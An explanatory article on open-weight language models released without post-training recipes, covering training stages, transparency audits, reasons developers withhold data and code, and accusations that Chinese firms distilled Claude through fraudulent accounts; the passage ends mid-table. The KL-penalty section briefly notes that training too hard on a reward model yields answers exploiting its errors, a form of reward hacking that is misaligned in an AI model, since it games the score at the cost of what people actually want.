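# Open-weight AI models with undisclosed post-training recipes, and the replication of open reasoning models

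## What is an open-weight model, and what is a training recipe?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers (billions of them in a current language model) that the model uses to predict what comes next in a text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, adapt it and look inside it, but they don't necessarily know how the weights were produced. A developer produces them using particular texts, tasks, scoring rules, settings and programs, applied in a particular order. The training recipe is everything someone would need to repeat that process, and most of the strongest open-weight models are released without one.

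The gap matters most for post-training, which follows a model's long initial training on ordinary text. There the model learns to answer questions, refuse some requests and, if it is a "reasoning model", write a long chain of thought before answering. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, outside teams have tried to rebuild this kind of training from published descriptions.

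### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. People use it through Anthropic's service, and the company keeps the weights, data and training code private. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August 2026, is open-weight. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of open-weight families generally withhold the exact pretraining data, the order in which the model was trained on it, and the complete state of the training program.

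K2-Horizon is a fully open family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), links to 380 saved checkpoints (copies of the weights at successive points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The institute released the pretraining data as files, but for the later stages it mostly released the programs that generate the data. Rerunning them should produce similar examples, but probably not the same ones.

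Some models are only partly open. In a lecture at Harvard (Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*), the researcher Nathan Lambert treats openness as a spectrum and puts Nvidia's Nemotron models in the middle, because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all of it. A model can also have a permissive licence without a public training recipe. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the weights but contains no information about how DeepSeek trained them.

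The best-known attempt to say what "open source" should mean for AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition of open source software. Its Open Source AI Definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. To make those freedoms real, a developer has to supply:

- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to get whatever is public or for sale.
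- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, with the settings used.
- **Parameters:** the weights themselves.

People disagree about whether releasing data information is enough without the data itself. Bruce Schneier, the security writer, objected in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that the law often allows training on data that nobody may redistribute, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. That argument is strong for hospital records and scraped web pages, but it seems a good deal weaker for the scoring scripts and lists of arithmetic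 prompts common in reasoning recipes. In practice, the dispute hardly affects the leading models, which miss even the looser standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that shipped the data recipe the definition calls for.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, is a year old and no longer near the frontier. It is still a good model to follow through training, because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a number for nearly every step.

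**Pretraining** starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights after every batch of text to make the correct token slightly more likely. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, and took about 44 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors.

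Before post-training, a language model continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before any post-training, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush and then rambles through the governor of Florida, an executive order and a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an Ai2 model with full post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

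To repeat pretraining, an outsider needs the training text, its order, the code, the settings and a lot of money. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating SmolLM3-3B, a small model with an open recipe, would cost $719,000 in computing.

**Mid-training** continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective dataset. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the team deliberately included instructions and chains of thought. A further stage of training on long documents increased the amount of text the model can handle at once. A "base" model may therefore have seen plenty of worked reasoning before it is trained specifically to reason.

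An experiment at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm shows how much is needed to repeat this stage properly. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) studied what trace a single document leaves in a model, which required two training runs that differed only in a few documents. Ai2's own run of the small OLMo 2 1B served as one. For the other, the researchers started from the checkpoint Ai2 had saved just before mid-training, together with the optimizer state (running statistics that the training program keeps alongside the weights). They rebuilt the official data order from its random seed and repeated the same 23,852 updates, with 0.197% of the text chunks swapped out. They then put both models through Ai2's post-training with identical data, order and seeds. A download of the final weights alone would not have included the earlier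 checkpoint, optimizer state, training data or seeds they needed.

**Supervised fine-tuning** is the first stage of post-training. The model trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns to imitate the answers. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version trained on about 2.27 million such examples. People wrote few of the reasoning chains in them. The team used chains from QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for most mathematics and code prompts, and chains from DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety prompts. The resulting model follows instructions and reasons at length, in a style somewhat like that of the models that produced the chains.

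To repeat the stage, an outsider needs the finished pairs, although the prompts, teacher models, sampling settings and filters used to make them might be enough. The recipe also includes human judgement. Ettinger and colleagues compared several learning rates (how far each update moves the weights), tested the candidates with informal "vibe-test" questions, and chose a weighted blend of two checkpoints.

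**Preference training** uses comparisons. In the version that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, people look at two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these verdicts to give any answer a score, with the preferred answer scoring higher. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards whatever scores well. Lambert writes the goal as maximising

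E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model in training, π, has drifted from the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training too hard on its score leads to answers that exploit its errors. To replicate this step, an outsider would need the comparisons, the reward model or the means to train it, the prompts and β. Even the fairly open InstructGPT paper reports using 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning but, as Lambert points out, not whether any of them had been used in an earlier stage.

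Ai2 used a now-common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no reward model. For each of 200,000 prompts, the preferred answer came from a strong Alibaba model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very weak model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. Fine-tuning a development model on only the preferred answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers raised it to 72.9. Someone who knew only the source of the preferred answers could easily have made the model worse by fine-tuning on them alone.

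**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. The model attempts a problem, the program compares the result with a known answer or runs the code against tests, and the model is rewarded if it succeeds. Olmo 3's set had about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Another language model scored the chat answers. This stage produces the finished reasoning model. Repeating it requires the prompts and their reference answers, the test cases, the checking code, the scoring model's instructions, the settings, and a system that can generate very long answers in bulk. For the 32-billion-parameter model, generating the answers took about five times as much computing as training on them.

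The order of these stages is also part of the recipe, and it varies between developers. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and then did the supervised fine-tuning.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

People in this field use "alignment" in a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, alignment training is the part of post-training that shapes what a model will and will not do, such as which requests it refuses. The wide sense covers all of post-training. Lambert quotes a well-known example of the wide sense from *LIMA*, which held that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that "alignment" merely teaches it which format to use with people. DPO is classed as a "direct alignment algorithm" even when the training data is algebra. Safety researchers who ask for alignment methods usually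 mean the narrow sense.

Safety training and reasoning training are hard to separate in an actual recipe. About 4% of the prompts in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning were safety prompts, in the same mix as the mathematics. One round of filtering removed unfinished reasoning chains and chains that reflected Chinese political values. Over the three stages of post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 57.6 to 62.7 to 64.6, and its safety score rose from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7. Safety data also affects other abilities. In a small trial, adding it to a reasoning mix raised a chat score from 19.0 to 33.0 and lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 31.7, though a drop of that size in one trial could be noise.

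Training a model to reason does not necessarily make it behave well. In the same evaluation, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B beat Olmo 3 on the 2025 AIME, 73.1 to 64.6, but scored 30.3 on safety against Olmo 3's 70.7. When a recipe includes training for both reasoning and good behaviour, a developer who keeps the reasoning recipe private will usually keep the alignment recipe private too, since much of it is in the same files.

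### One mathematics prompt

An easy mathematics problem is to find the probability that two fair dice add up to eight, which is 5/36. Suppose a technical report describes a whole stage of training in one sentence: the model did reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers, until convergence. (Lambert quotes the words "until convergence" in his account of DeepSeek R1.) What would have happened to the dice problem during that stage?

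Olmo 3's reasoning models drew about 30,000 mathematics prompts from five named public collections. Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, the team had it try each prompt eight times and dropped those it got right more than 62.5% of the time (six times or more). The algorithm learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right. This filter would almost certainly have removed the dice question. Filtering with a weaker model would have kept a different set. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team was short of time and computing power, so it started from the list it had filtered for the smaller one.

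If the question did survive, the score would depend on the checker. A model might give the correct answer as 10/72, or as 0.139, rounded to three decimal places. A program that compares characters would reject both. Olmo 3's checker cleans up the answer and passes it to SymPy, a free algebra program, so 10/72 should score 1, and 0.139 presumably scores 0.

A developer also has to decide how to treat answers that reach the length limit. Olmo 3's answers could be up to about 32,000 tokens long and averaged 14,628 in training. A chain of thought that reaches the limit has no final answer to check, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. The developer can count it as wrong, which pushes the model towards shorter answers, or leave it out of the update. Ettinger and colleagues tried leaving such answers out and saw no consistent gain.

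"Until convergence" is the vaguest part. Ai2 released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run for 21 more days on 224 processors and released the 2,300-step model as Olmo 3.1. The team stopped because it had run out of computing power, although the scores were still rising.

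## What do the leading open-weight developers publish, and what do they keep back?

Most of the leading open-weight developers publish their training methods but not their training examples or code. A release usually comes with a technical report that explains the method used at each stage of training, in order. The term "undisclosed recipe" is therefore only partly accurate for many of these models, because outsiders often know the method but don't have the examples or code.

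This is especially true of the Chinese companies, whose models are now among the most heavily used. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China.

### What the technical reports describe

Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked together on Olmo 3 at Ai2, reviewed several years of technical reports in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Their AI-assisted notes list each model's post-training stages in order. The table follows those notes, except for Llama 4.

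| Model | Released | Published outline of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | Six rounds. In each: train a reward model, sample several answers per prompt and keep the best, fine-tune on those, then apply DPO |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | No technical report |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Train six specialists by reinforcement learning, fine-tune one model on their outputs, then run reinforcement learning on mixed tasks |
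| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | Fine-tune, train about six specialist teachers, then distil them into one model |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Fine-tune on text, then run reinforcement learning on text and images together |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | Fine-tune, then run reinforcement learning for reasoning, for multi-step work with tools, and for general use |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Train more than ten specialists, then distil them into one model |

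Moonshot and Zhipu have since moved on to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

An outline like this used to cover a larger share of the work. The last step in the MiMo and V4 rows, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, shows what has changed. The developer first trains a separate teacher for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own answer to a prompt, and the training program compares the student with the relevant teacher at every token. If π_S(v) is the probability the student gives to token v at that point, and π_T(v) is the teacher's, training tries to reduce

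KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ_v π_S(v) · log[π_S(v) / π_T(v)]

The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it becomes large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the teacher rates very unlikely. The method is called "on-policy" because the student generates the text, so the corrections apply to mistakes it actually makes. The notes give three reasons why the method appeared. First, reinforcement learning had become expensive, and training for mathematics, code and tool use in a single run eventually improves one skill but worsens another. Second, specialists are cheap to make, and separate teams can build them at the same time. Third, researchers had learned more about how to do on-policy distillation well.

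A developer can publish that formula in full and still reveal very little of what an outsider would need to repeat the step. For DeepSeek V4, the outsider would need more than ten teacher models, each trained with its own examples, prompts and reward rules, and would need to know which prompts went to which teacher.

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 describes in detail how the company made its fine-tuning data, but doesn't provide the data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models includes the relevant passage in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, a file of evidence compiled for a transparency index. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. For the reasoning problems, it wanted to use answers from an internal version of R1, which were accurate but rambling and badly formatted. So it trained an expert model for each domain on two versions of every problem, one with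 the original answer and one with R1's answer plus a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the problem) that encouraged the model to reflect and check its work. After hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, the expert had learned to produce answers like R1's without the system prompt. DeepSeek then sampled answers from the expert, discarded the weaker ones, and trained V3 on the rest.

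An engineer at another company could learn a good deal from this passage but couldn't rebuild the 1.5 million examples from it. The passage explains the purpose of the system prompt without reproducing it, and it omits the list of problems and the standard an answer had to meet to be kept. It gives the number of steps only as "hundreds".

Meta published a detailed report on Llama 3, including the six-round procedure in the table, but released no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). It published only a model card, a shorter document that accompanies the weights, and a blog post. According to the extracts in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the card gives the sizes of the two Llama 4 models, the amount of pretraining data (about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens) and the computing time used for pretraining (7.38 million processor-hours). The blog post adds that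 Meta distilled both models from a larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth. There is almost nothing on post-training, apart from remarks such as one that experts' assessments of child-safety risks informed further fine-tuning.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest attempt to measure such differences is an annual index of AI companies. Its December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the company's flagship model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use. Two members of the team independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion, then invited the companies to respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

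Seven companies, including Meta and IBM, submitted accounts of what they disclose. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, so the team searched their public documents, and a Chinese-speaking author handled the material that was not in English. The team also ran an AI agent over the same sources to find information people had missed.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41. The five companies with open-weight flagships scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but only because of IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which scored 66. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30, so by this measure they were slightly less transparent than the closed companies, whose average works out at about 35.

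DeepSeek's total score understates how much it discloses about training, because the total also covers matters such as usage statistics and protection for whistleblowers. DeepSeek scored zero on most topics concerning how people use its model, but it earned 11 points on the 34 indicators about what went into the model. The average on those indicators was 9.2 and the median 6, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 each. Meta earned 7, mostly for disclosing things like the name of its web crawler, its use of Facebook and Instagram posts, and its carbon emissions. DeepSeek discloses much more than Meta about how its model was trained, although their totals differ by a single point.

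The indicators most closely related to the recipe show this more directly. The table draws on the index's results, the evidence files for DeepSeek and Meta, and Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*.

| What the company disclosed | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | Llama 4 (Meta) | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages of training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The aim of each stage | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
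| Abilities targeted in post-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety measures added in post-training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amount of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where to get all obtainable training data | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training code | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Total score out of 100** | **32** | **26** | **31** | **95** |

DeepSeek and Alibaba published their methods but withheld their materials. Meta withheld its materials and most of its method. Outsiders are unlikely to have overlooked a document, because Meta supplied the account itself and wrote nothing under "training stages". IBM was the only one of the thirteen companies to release training code.

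A "yes" can still mean little. Alibaba received credit for describing all its training stages, and the scorers counted two of them in post-training. But the text they quote describes two "core objectives": letting users control how long the model thinks, and transferring abilities from large models to small ones. Another passage they quote from the same Qwen report mentions a "four-stage training method". The scorers may have miscounted, but the number of stages made no difference to the score. The rule for training code is also lenient, since the code a company releases doesn't have to match the code it used.

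The index also has no indicator specifically for reward rules, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) or intermediate checkpoints, all of which matter a great deal in post-training. A company that releases no training code has presumably kept back the program that calculates its rewards, even if its report explains the rules in words. But even IBM's perfect score on the 34 training indicators doesn't prove that someone could repeat Granite's post-training.

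IBM discloses much more than its rivals do. It reported that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million in total: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good hyperparameters, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Post-training, including those experiments, therefore cost as much as the final pretraining run. None of the other open-weight developers in the index gave a full cost, though DeepSeek published figures for computing alone.

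The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but some of the decline must come from a harder test. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made several of the rest stricter. Developers also stopped disclosing some information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of computing behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The team's selection leaves out several open-weight developers. Zhipu, which develops GLM, didn't reply to the team's invitation, and Nvidia, which releases much of its training data, declined to take part. Non-profit developers such as Ai2 were not eligible. The team scored OpenAI on o3, Mistral on Mistral Medium 3 and Amazon on Nova Premier, all closed models, so the results don't measure how open OpenAI was about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

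### Disclosure from one release to the next

A company-level score can't show whether a developer's documentation gets better or worse over a series of models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the index's indicators to individual releases. They scored only pretraining documentation and gave no credit for information about instruction tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, so their scores are not direct evidence of how well developers document post-training.

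Their sample has 41 entries, 27 open-weight and 14 fully open, from 17 model families. Some entries group several sizes of one model. They stopped searching for reports on August 29, 2026. An AI model, GPT-5.6, extracted evidence from the developers' documents and proposed scores, and both authors then checked all of them. The second author reviewed the first's records instead of scoring from scratch, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

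The open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24, and the fully open ones averaged 16.07. The best open-weight entry scored 10, below the worst fully open entry's 14. Part of the gap follows from the definition, since Islam and Zaman counted a model as fully open partly because its developer had released training code and data. But the two indicators that match the definition most directly, for training code and replicable data, account for only two of the roughly eleven points between the averages.

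Among the 27 open-weight entries, disclosure becomes rarer as it becomes more useful to someone trying to repeat the work. The number of entries that met each requirement was:

| Information about pretraining | Open-weight entries (of 27) |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | 23 |
| Why the developer processed the data | 14 |
| Which processing methods it used | 10 |
| How it carried them out | 6 |
| How it acquired the data | 5 |
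| Share of each language | 2 |
| Data replicable by outsiders | 0 |
| Training code | 0 |

Many developers say they filtered their data to remove poor text, but far fewer describe the filter well enough for someone else to build it. Post-training descriptions often have the same weakness, as the V3 passage shows, although nobody has done a similar count of them across models.

DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for each of its first three entries to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2, and 3 for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. The decline may reflect growing secrecy, but the audit's scoring rule probably accounts for some of it. Islam and Zaman credited a model with information from an earlier report only if the later documents stated that it still applied. Their source list includes DeepSeek's first report as evidence for its second and third entries, but not for V3 or anything after it, so some of the lost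 points may reflect a missing cross-reference. The audit also doesn't count the post-training outlines that DeepSeek continued to publish in this period.

Scores for other model families both rose and fell. Llama's score went from 10 to 6 to 8 over three generations. Meta named the datasets behind the first Llama model and gave the proportion it drew from each. Its later reports gave only broad categories, although for Llama 3.1 it again explained how it had processed the text. Alibaba's Qwen went from 5 to 3 and back to 5, and Microsoft's Phi rose from 5 to 9 and then fell to 3. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, scores fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7.

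A developer can lose a point without becoming more closed. Olmo 3 is fully open and scored 17, the same as Olmo 2, but it lost credit for three indicators, including one for the amount of computing in the final run, and gained credit for three others. Some criteria are also so strict that they produce odd results. No entry earned the point for external access to the training data, even though several of the developers have put their data online for anyone to download. This is probably because the original criterion requires the developer to name an independent organisation that has access.

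The audit has no entries for Kimi, GLM, MiniMax (another Chinese family of models), gpt-oss or Llama 4. It normally included a model only if the developer had published a technical report or research paper, which favours better-documented releases. If anything, the average of 5.19 overstates how much open-weight developers as a whole disclose.

### Mozilla's sixteen releases

Mozilla's 2026 review found no data recipe in any of sixteen notable open releases. It is much simpler than the other two, marking each release "yes", "partial / gated" or "no" on a set of criteria without measuring how detailed the technical report is. DeepSeek describes its methods at length and Meta says almost nothing about them, but both would be marked as missing a data recipe.

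Mozilla also mixes up two standards. Next to the finding, it lists ten points as the Open Source Initiative's definition, including free redistribution, source code and technology-neutral licensing. Those points come from the Initiative's older definition of open source software, which has no requirement for training data. The requirement that all sixteen releases failed comes from the separate Open Source AI Definition. The finding still makes sense, but a developer could do well on most of the ten points by choosing a permissive licence.

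The sixteen are evidently a selection of prominent releases that leaves out the fully open projects. In the same review's introductory letter, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code. That model can't be among the sixteen, since they all lack a data recipe, and Olmo 3, whose training data is public, presumably isn't either. The result therefore applies to the best-known open-weight models and doesn't show that nobody releases the data.

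## Why do developers release weights but keep the recipe?

Releasing weights attracts users to a company's model, while releasing the recipe would help rivals build their next models. This probably explains most of the secrecy, though copyright lawsuits and accusations of copying from American models give some developers other reasons to withhold their recipes. Developers have said much more about why they release weights than about why they withhold recipes, and most explanations of the secrecy come from observers. OpenAI was an exception when it cited competition and safety for leaving the data and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, but GPT-4 was a closed model.

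### What a company gains from releasing weights

The first reason developers release weights is to get people to use the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the software company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind Kimi, still makes money from models that anyone can download. It charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable, and its financial adviser says its annual recurring revenue exceeds $200 million. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary server, so most customers would presumably rather pay someone to run it.

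Morningstar analyst Chelsey Tam says in Antena 3 CNN's Romanian version of a CNN report that many organisations value running a model themselves because it keeps sensitive data under their control.

Outsiders also improve a released model at no cost to its developer. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma says the developer gains "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself", which she thinks is especially useful to a company trying to displace an established one. This outside help is more attractive to Chinese companies because US export controls have left them with weaker chips, so they benefit when other people find ways to run their models more efficiently.

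Companies that sell cloud computing or chips can profit from open models no matter who makes them. Microsoft and Nvidia were among more than 20 companies that urged the US government in July 2026 not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. They argued in a letter that a ban would weaken competition and leave the technology in a few hands, but GZERO Media sees a commercial motive. Governments have an interest too. Beijing may gain influence as more foreign companies build on Chinese models, and President Xi Jinping has presented China's approach as a fairer alternative to closed American models.

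None of these gains requires users to know how the developer trained the model.

### Competition

A lead in this market lasts only a few months. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. A competitor who copies the weights gets a model that its developer will soon replace, while one who has the recipe could start building the replacement.

A good recipe can save a lot of computing power. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, changes to K3's architecture, training methods and "data recipes" made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as the previous generation. If that figure is taken literally, a company using the older methods could get the same result with 40% of the computing power by adopting all of those changes. Some of the gain comes from the architecture, which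 Moonshot can't hide because nobody can run the weights without it. The training methods and data are easier to keep private.

Rivals adopt published methods quickly. Interconnects credits Xiaomi with introducing multi-teacher on-policy distillation in January 2026, and DeepSeek and Nvidia had used it by June. DeepSeek may already have been working toward this method, because it had raised the idea of combining specialist models in a revision of its V3 paper.

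But knowing the published method isn't enough to make it work. Nvidia developed the teachers and the student in parallel, and as a result found that it couldn't simply merge teachers trained in very different ways into one student. Published settings can be just as hard to use. Finbarr Timbers points out that the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 reports give opposite advice on temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are during training. One recommends lowering it as training proceeds, and the other recommends raising it. A competitor who reads both still has to experiment, but with either company's data, code and reward rules, it could at least start from a setup that worked.

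Nathan Lambert, who used to press developers to share more, says the split of computing between pretraining and post-training is about the hardest thing to get them to disclose, because it shows where a company expects progress or thinks it is weak. This is his account as an observer who has asked developers for information.

Competition gives a company a reason to withhold its data, code and reward rules. That reason is weakest for finished example answers, because anyone with the weights can generate more of them. In one small case, Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. But outsiders can't tell from the weights which prompts the developer discarded or how its reward program scored a partly correct answer.

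Competition does not fully explain why developers keep their recipes private. If it did, companies that make their money from other businesses should be more open. Nvidia and IBM are, but Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, and Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, both keep their training data and code private.

### Copyright

If a developer names its sources, copyright owners can find out that it used their work and sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, which Lichtenberg (2026) puts at about $3,000 a book for some 500,000 works. At that rate, settling over 2,000 books would cost $6 million, roughly what DeepSeek spent on the base model behind R1.

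In June 2025, before the settlement, the judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The settlement didn't establish that training on books is illegal. The legal problem was where the files came from, which a full data recipe would disclose.

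A developer's disclosures can be used against it in court. Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, in its paper on the first Llama model, and a group of authors cited the paper when they sued Meta in July 2023. Meta won on the main claim in June 2025, though the judge said that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that training of this kind would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta described the training data for Llama 2 more vaguely, but it released that model in the same month that the authors sued, so it had probably decided to do so before the lawsuit. Fear of such lawsuits may still have influenced the decision.

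Copyright is a good explanation for why developers withhold pretraining text, especially books. It is a weaker explanation for withholding post-training prompts, since many come from public collections. It hardly applies to reward rules, such as a program that checks whether 10/72 equals 5/36, or to most training code, because neither contains text from books.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Developers are often open about distilling other companies' models when the licence allows it. Ai2, for example, named the models that wrote Olmo 3's reasoning chains. Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to train on Claude's answers, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A developer that had trained on Claude's answers and then published its fine-tuning data would be publishing evidence that it had broken Anthropic's terms.

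Suspicion first fell on DeepSeek in January 2025, when media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought it had used OpenAI's outputs to train R1. DeepSeek responded during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model had trained on the web, including whatever AI-written text was there.

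Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure it was true, but thought other teams' replication attempts had shown that DeepSeek's method works well enough without OpenAI's examples. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but it can't establish what was in the training data, which DeepSeek did not publish.

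Anthropic made the next, far more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted coding and tool use, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

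DeepSeek's total is only a tenth of the 1.5 million examples it had used to fine-tune V3, but the requests are directly relevant to the recipe. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which would make Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Others asked it to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer. This does not contradict DeepSeek's statement about R1, which concerned OpenAI's models, and Anthropic did not link the traffic to R1.

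Anthropic said it had identified the companies through network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It published its conclusions but not the logs. It also isn't neutral, since it competes with all three companies and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

The US government made similar accusations. In April, the State Department ordered a worldwide effort to draw attention to what it described as widespread theft from American AI companies by Chinese ones, including Moonshot, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. In July, six days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions. Moonshot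 denied the charge and told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts also doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launches were so close together. There was some public evidence for the accusation. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI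 safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that the training data contained a good deal of Claude's text, but the text could have come from the web or from older Claude models.

Moonshot's denial also does not fully rule out training on Claude's answers. Its reported remarks were about where K3's performance came from, and a company can train on those answers while also improving its architecture.

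More specific allegations followed in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the counts:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
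| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

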